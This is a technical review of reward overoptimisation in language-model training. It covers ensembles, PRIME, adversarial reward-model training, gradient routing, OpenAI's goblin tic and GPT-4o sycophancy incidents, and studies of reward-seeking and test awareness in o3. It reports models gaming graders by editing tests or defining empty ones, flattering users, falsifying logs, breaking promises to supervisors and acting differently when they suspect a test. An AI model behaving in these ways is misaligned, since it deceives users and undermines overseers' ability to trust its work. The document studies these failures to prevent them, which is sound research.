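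Adding members to an ensemble does not correct a flaw they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training converges to the best policy for the members' average score, which includes any bias they have in common. Members may share more flaws when the ensemble is designed to save memory. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small output layers to one shared network and takes the lowest score, but any feature that the shared network represents wrongly will distort all the scores.

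Few developers can afford to pretrain five language models, so the practical substitute is combining public reward models from different families. This has also produced mixed results. When Wang and colleagues trained on the lower of two proxy reward models' scores, the gold reward rose but the judges' win rate fell. Gadetsky and colleagues compared two process reward models, which policies exploited in different ways. Scoring each exploit with both models would show whether taking the lower score could have prevented it.

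Disagreement is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and gold reward. It was −0.70 on answers chosen to make the models disagree, but only −0.05 on the starting policy's answers, where penalizing disagreement therefore mostly adds noise.

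### Updating the reward model on every batch

An ensemble stays fixed while the policy changes. If the developer instead retrains the reward model on the policy's newest answers, an exploit should stop earning high reward soon after it appears. For a process reward model, this normally requires fresh step labels for every batch, which is too expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that needs only the result of a correctness check. PRIME builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed how to get step scores from a model trained only on final results.

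The reward model is itself a language model, with probabilities π_φ. A frozen copy of the starting policy, π₀, serves as the reference. The reward for the t-th token is

r(yₜ) = β · log( π_φ(yₜ | text so far) / π₀(yₜ | text so far) )

Here β is a scale factor, set to 0.05, not the weight of a KL penalty. The token rewards sum to β · log( π_φ(y) / π₀(y) ), which is the score R(y) of the whole answer. Training uses σ(R) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct, with the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary outcome reward model. For a 500-token answer, the prediction is 0.9 if the reward model makes each token about 9 per cent more probable than the reference does.

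It is not obvious why the score of a single token should mean anything, since no label refers to it. The reason is that a language model's probabilities are consistent: the probability of a partial answer equals the sum of the probabilities of all its completions. It follows that the rewards up to token t add up to

β · log( average of exp( R(y) / β ) )

where the average is over the ways the reference would complete the answer. The running total is therefore an estimate of how well the answer can still turn out, and a token's reward is the change in that estimate. With β this small the best completions dominate the average, so the estimate is optimistic.

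This form of reward leaves little to gain from literal repetition. When a response keeps repeating a line, the reference model soon gives the line's tokens probabilities of about 0.99. No probability exceeds 1, so the reward for a token with a reference probability of 0.99 is at most 0.05 × log(1/0.99), or about 0.0005.

In each training step, the policy answers 256 questions four times each, and a program checks the answers. The reward model scores every token and then learns from the check results. The policy then learns from both the success reward and the token rewards. The policy and the reward model start from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so every token reward is zero at first.

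After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0 per cent on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, up from 28.8 before reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues report an average of 36.9 for the success reward alone, but the seven scores they list average 38.1, which reduces PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. PRIME reached the same training accuracy in 40 per cent of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, an increase of 28 per cent, although Cui and colleagues report 24. With either figure, PRIME was about twice as fast overall.

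To test whether the updates mattered, the researchers trained another reward model in advance on 500,000 additional examples, then used it once frozen and once with updates. The frozen version was highly accurate at first in distinguishing the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. With updates, accuracy rose during training and the policy did better. The best policy came from the reward model with no advance training, which had learned only from the policy's own answers. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work consistent with these results, which found that such token rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly.

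PRIME's rewards are differences in a potential that is not zero at the end of an answer, so a policy could exploit their sum. Cui and colleagues tried using the same potential only as a baseline, which amounts to setting its final value to zero, and the results were clearly worse. PRIME's benefit seems to come from the part of the reward that the invariance theorem doesn't cover, and only constant updates to the reward model keep the policy from exploiting that part.

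The method may also influence answer length. As described, it subtracts the other answers' average token reward from every token's reward. A similar baseline led one of the PURE policies to write its whole solution as a single step. A policy can't merge tokens, but it can write fewer of them when the average is positive and more when it is negative.

PRIME's main limit is that it needs a correctness check for every problem it trains on. The check can give partial credit, since PRIME's own coding reward was the share of tests passed, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) is slightly too strict in describing PRIME as applicable only where outcomes are simply right or wrong. A developer who turned to a learned reward because there was nothing to check answers against cannot use PRIME.

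### New comparisons in rounds

When there is no correctness check, people or a stronger model must supply the fresh labels, which is practical only between training runs. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, and the latest policy wrote both answers.

The advantage of pooling the comparisons from all rounds was clearest at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round, however, the pool was four times the size of the first round's data, so some of the gain came from having more data. Two other variants held the amount of data constant. One trained the reward model only on the newest comparisons, and the other on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Both still avoided the collapse that occurred in the first round at high divergences, probably because the comparisons now covered answers like those that training produces.

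After the third round, when the gains faded, the average proxy and gold scores were close, but in every round the full distributions of the two scores grew apart again at high KL divergences. A developer who looks only at average scores could therefore conclude too early that the reward model has been repaired.

The small starting dataset probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The first round had only about 1,000 comparisons, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models needed 2,000 to do much better than guessing. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons should expect a smaller improvement from the second round.

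Wolf and colleagues looked for ways to avoid retraining on an ever larger pool. When the reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging those from all rounds did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million, both the average and the lowest score came close to the result of retraining on the pool by the fourth round. They also tried to reduce policy training by starting each round from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily from round to round, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

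### Training against an adversary

In repeated rounds, the developer learns of a flaw only after a policy has exploited it. Adversarial training searches for flaws on purpose. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a second policy to write answers that the reward model likes and that are nevertheless bad. Since no gold judgement is available for every attempt, another reward model stands in for it. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the other, with both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the adversary's reward is

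R₁ − λ · R₂, provided that R₁ exceeds the starting policy's average for that prompt

An attempt that misses this threshold always earns less than one that meets it. The weight λ was around 10, so a good answer that both models score 1 earns about −9, while gibberish that the first model scores 1 and the second scores −3 earns about 31.

The researchers kept the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each with an ordinary answer of above-average score and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They then added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data and retrained the reward model from scratch. This required no new human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

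Human annotators checked sampled pairs from the attack on three untreated reward models. They confirmed that it had succeeded in 100 per cent of the pairs for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83 per cent for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79 per cent for a Nemotron model with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

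Bukharin and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against repaired and ordinary reward models of the same size. Policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In a simulated setting with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold reward they reached was only slightly higher than with the ordinary model. So the repair mainly gives the developer more time to stop training, and does less to improve the final policy. It also did at least as well as two ensemble rules, the average and the average minus the standard deviation.

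The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. A much simpler baseline also did well. It adds comparisons in which one answer belongs to a different prompt. This trains the reward model to check that an answer fits the question, which the process reward models in *Reward Under Attack* often failed to do.

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that both reward models share, because the adversary loses reward when the second model also gives a high score. When the researchers trained an ordinary policy for three times the best number of steps, its answers were often still good but had quirks such as excessive formatting. Under a strict criterion, no more than 3 per cent were successful attacks. The adversary found gibberish, while the ordinary policy drifted towards answers that both reward models may well have scored highly. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the trained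 policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to each other.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find a reward model's errors without using a second reward model. They use the model's own scores to steer a language model, as it writes, towards variants of an answer that keep its quality but get the wrong score. Fine-tuning the reward model on a small set of these failures improved robustness by 35 to 45 per cent on average, with models including Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The search depends on knowing that each variant is as good or as bad as the original.

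For mathematics, a program can settle that question. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (ICML 2026), one model learns to insert plausible but wrong steps, and the process reward model learns to catch them. Automatic mathematical checks decide whether a step is wrong, so they can find errors that several reward models miss because of a shared flaw. The improved reward model made problem-solving more accurate, with the largest gains on kinds of problems absent from its training. This approach suits wrong steps much better than empty ones, which contain nothing false for a program to find.

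### Confining what the policy learns from flagged outputs

If a developer has a monitor that recognises some exploits, the simplest way to use it is to penalise the outputs it flags. But this lowers the reward only for those outputs, so training can shift the policy towards exploits that the monitor misses.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) presents GRAFT, a method that controls which parameters change during training and leaves the reward as it is. GRAFT adds a small set of parameters, called the forget adapter, to the policy. When a monitor flags an output, GRAFT directs what the policy learns from that output into the adapter. The adapter stays active throughout training, and the developer removes it at the end. Flagged outputs keep their reward, so the policy earns no extra reward by avoiding the monitor.

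Before the adapter was removed, the trained policy used one kind of exploit, based on trivial tests, in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. After removal, exploits of every kind fell to nearly zero, including those that the monitor could not detect. Without the routing, the policy learned both detectable and undetectable exploits. This is probably because once the adapter produces an exploit reliably, the other parameters have little left to learn from it, whether or not the monitor flags a given instance. In some cases the adapter also captured different exploits in other environments.

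The method still needs a monitor that catches a fair share of the exploits, and the exploit has to be separable from the skill. That is plausible for cheating on a test but less so for long answers, where the same habit produces both useful explanation and padding. The released policy also differs from the one that earned the reward, so measurements from the training run don't apply to it and the developer has to start testing again after the removal.

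### Choosing a repair

The experiments used different policies, rewards and measures, so their gains can't be ranked against each other, but the repairs' requirements are easier to compare.

| Repair | What it needs | What it fixed | Scale of the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Four or five reward models scoring every answer | Errors that the members do not share | Policy of 1.4 billion parameters; reward models up to 3 billion |
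| Updates on every batch | A correctness check for every problem | A reward model that loses accuracy as the policy changes | Policy and reward model of 7 billion |
| Repeated rounds | New comparisons and a full training run per round | The collapse of gold reward at high KL divergence | Policy of 410 million; reward models up to 160 million |
| Adversarial training | A second reward model and three times the compute | Bad answers on which two reward models disagree | Training with 8 billion; attacks on models up to 340 billion |
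| Removable adapter | A monitor that catches some of the exploits | Exploits of both flagged and unflagged kinds | Test environments with known exploits |

An easy way to narrow the choice of repair is to score the exploiting answers from the failed run with a reward model from another family. If that model scores them low, an ensemble or an adversary can use the disagreement between the two models. If it also scores them high, the information has to come from outside the reward models, through a correctness check or new comparisons in which someone marks those answers as bad.

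## Tracing an exploit in a released model

These repairs require the developer to know which reward went wrong. That is obvious in an experiment with one or two rewards, but a commercial chat model trains on many rewards over several stages, and its successor may learn from its outputs, so an odd habit could have many sources. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits in ChatGPT, one mostly harmless and one serious, and traced both at least partly to a reward.

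### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem especially alarming.

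The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". A Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as a response under the other settings. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports an OpenAI chart showing that mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881 per cent, roughly a factor of 40, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions fell under the Efficient and Professional personalities.

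Mentions of goblins seemed to grow from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the rewards used in training, although a prompt that asks for playful language might produce some mentions on its own. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

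Comparing outputs for the same task was the right test, but OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences. A share of 76.2 per cent requires at least 21 datasets. If there were exactly 21, and creatures had no effect on the reward, outputs with creatures would score higher in 16 or more of them by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. Because the reward was picked out for looking suspicious, this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

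The comparison also does not show that the word itself raised the score. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A developer could find out by replacing the word and rescoring the answer, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did with formatting. The cause makes little difference to what the policy learns, because training makes any feature that high-scoring answers share more common.

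OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a trained reward model or a language model prompted to act as a judge. It was almost certainly one of the two, because nerdiness can't be scored by checking for a correct answer.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt.

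One would expect this if training changed parameters that both settings share. Adding 2.3 to a rare word's logit makes the word about ten times as probable, whatever the prompt. Mentions might rise from 1 in 100 answers to nearly 10 in 100 under the Nerdy personality, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 elsewhere. The relative increase is then about the same in both settings, though a simple count still makes the habit look specific to that personality.

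Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to reproduce the spread in small models without using a reward. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under a fixed system prompt on example answers that always included the word "goblin", then counted mentions under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others. After training with a playful mentor's prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to the training prompt.

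They repeated this with other behaviours, training 120 fine-tuned models in all. Habits spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its default one. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

The playful-mentor result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, since Nerdy was a playful mentor too. Much of the conflict may come from measuring the gap in percentage points. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is only 0.09 percentage points, but ChatGPT has so many users that somebody will notice it.

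OpenAI also describes a second route, through the training data:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these contain a creature.
2. Creatures become more common in the answers that the policy samples.
3. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns the word from the examples as well, and uses it more.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused outputs in the fine-tuning data would explain the increase. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward may also have reinforced the tic directly during that training. OpenAI warns that reusing outputs in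 preference data can also spread a tic. This could do more damage, because the next reward model might learn to score mentions of goblins higher.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. But retiring a personality doesn't change the model's parameters, and a third of the mentions had come from other settings. If Nerdy's users moved to those settings, mentions would fall to about 34 per cent of their former level and stay there. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

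Zhao and colleagues propose a way to contain such a habit. While the model trains under one prompt, a KL penalty keeps its answers under the default prompt close to what they were before. With Qwen3-4B and the helpful-assistant prompt, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56 to 61 per cent.

The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning on coding problems, where the grading program had a known flaw that made it accept any answer that defined its own empty test. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy used this trick to submit wrong solutions 49.8 per cent of the time, and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt tested, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2 per cent, compared with 45.4 for ordinary GRPO and 38.0 before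 training. A standard KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the exploit, but accuracy reached only 40.7 per cent. The accuracy figures are rough because runs differed by several points, and the result may not carry over to a learned reward whose flaws are harder to distinguish from good work.

### The update that flattered users

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o with a fault that was much worse and is harder to count. The update, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

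In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the changes combined in the update, which included better use of the model's memory of each user, fresher data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

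When the policy samples a new answer during training, no user has clicked a button on it yet, so the new signal presumably came from a model trained to predict clicks. That model would be a learned reward, though OpenAI doesn't describe it.

Reward changes that each pass testing alone can still cause a failure when combined, which only a test of the combined reward would show. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new rewards scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If only one new reward is added, with a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125. If both are added with a quarter each, the flattering answer leads by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05.

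OpenAI's pre-release tests of the combined model missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The clicks had just become part of the reward, so the trial was no longer an independent measure.

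The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked with the model at length. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had reacted well to it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction, and to release some updates to volunteers first. It did not say it would stop rewarding the model for users' clicks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands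 all the ways it can go wrong.

### A habit or a search for reward

When GPT-5.5 mentions goblins while fixing code, it is acting out of habit, since the Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. A policy could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. Retraining on clean data should wear down a habit, but a reward-seeking policy would give up one exploit when the reward changed and look for another. It would also behave well in any test it recognised as one.

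Some exploits carry over from one task to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a policy to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the gaming of code from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. In their survey, Wang and colleagues interpret such results as a policy learning to follow whatever signal is easiest to optimise. The same numbers would also fit a policy that had become careless about quality in general. Detectors trained on one exploit transferred fairly well between sycophancy and excessive length, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 where guessing scores 0.5, but they scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when code gaming was involved. This gives some reason to doubt that all three exploits have a single underlying cause.

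A model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. They found that the model increasingly reasoned about how its work might be graded, rewarded or monitored, even where the task did not mention these things. On alignment tests outside this training, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Reasoning about oversight also increased in a test where total length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

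Later safety training reduced this reasoning in some tests but not in others. In a test where the model could falsify log entries, the reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of answers, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In a test where a high score would stop the model's deployment, the reasoning rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. The drop in the first test is ambiguous, because the model may have stopped writing such thoughts down while still acting on them.

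### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research wanted to measure reward-seeking without relying on a model's written reasoning. If a policy seeks reward, its behaviour should change when it learns that the grader wants something else. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described a grader's preferences as fact. Stating those preferences in the prompt is unreliable because capable models may suspect a test.

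Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, had already used documents of this sort to teach a model about the biases of learned reward models. The model then acted on biases that it had not been trained to exploit, which goes beyond repeating a rewarded trick. But the researchers built the model to have this objective, so their result shows that a policy can generalise in this way but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training leads to it.

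In the newer study, early trials with documents about one party's wishes failed. A model that read that the grader liked a certain coding style might conclude that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, either users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and the other party its opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. The measure is

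(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other party prefers f)

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that always obeys the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, as the original model did.

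They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, fine-tuning 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over each of the three other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

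Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

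In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference from the grader. Documents saying that the grader favored finishing the task barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise. The checkpoint became mostly honest when the documents said that the grader favored honesty, even though they also said that its developers wanted the task done. A test with falsified logs gave similar results.

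These results come from one training run, and the study's main text leaves open whether any of the rewards in that run were learned. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks graded by unit tests, so their reward was a program rather than a learned model. Both learned to pass by editing the test files. On one coding style, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than how to do that.

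The effect could be weaker with a learned reward, because it is harder for a policy to infer from the task what a preference reward model will score highly than what will pass unit tests. A developer could check this with the same method by measuring the gap at several checkpoints of a training run that uses a reward model. A rising gap would be a useful warning, but a gap near zero would be less informative, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and models often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks.
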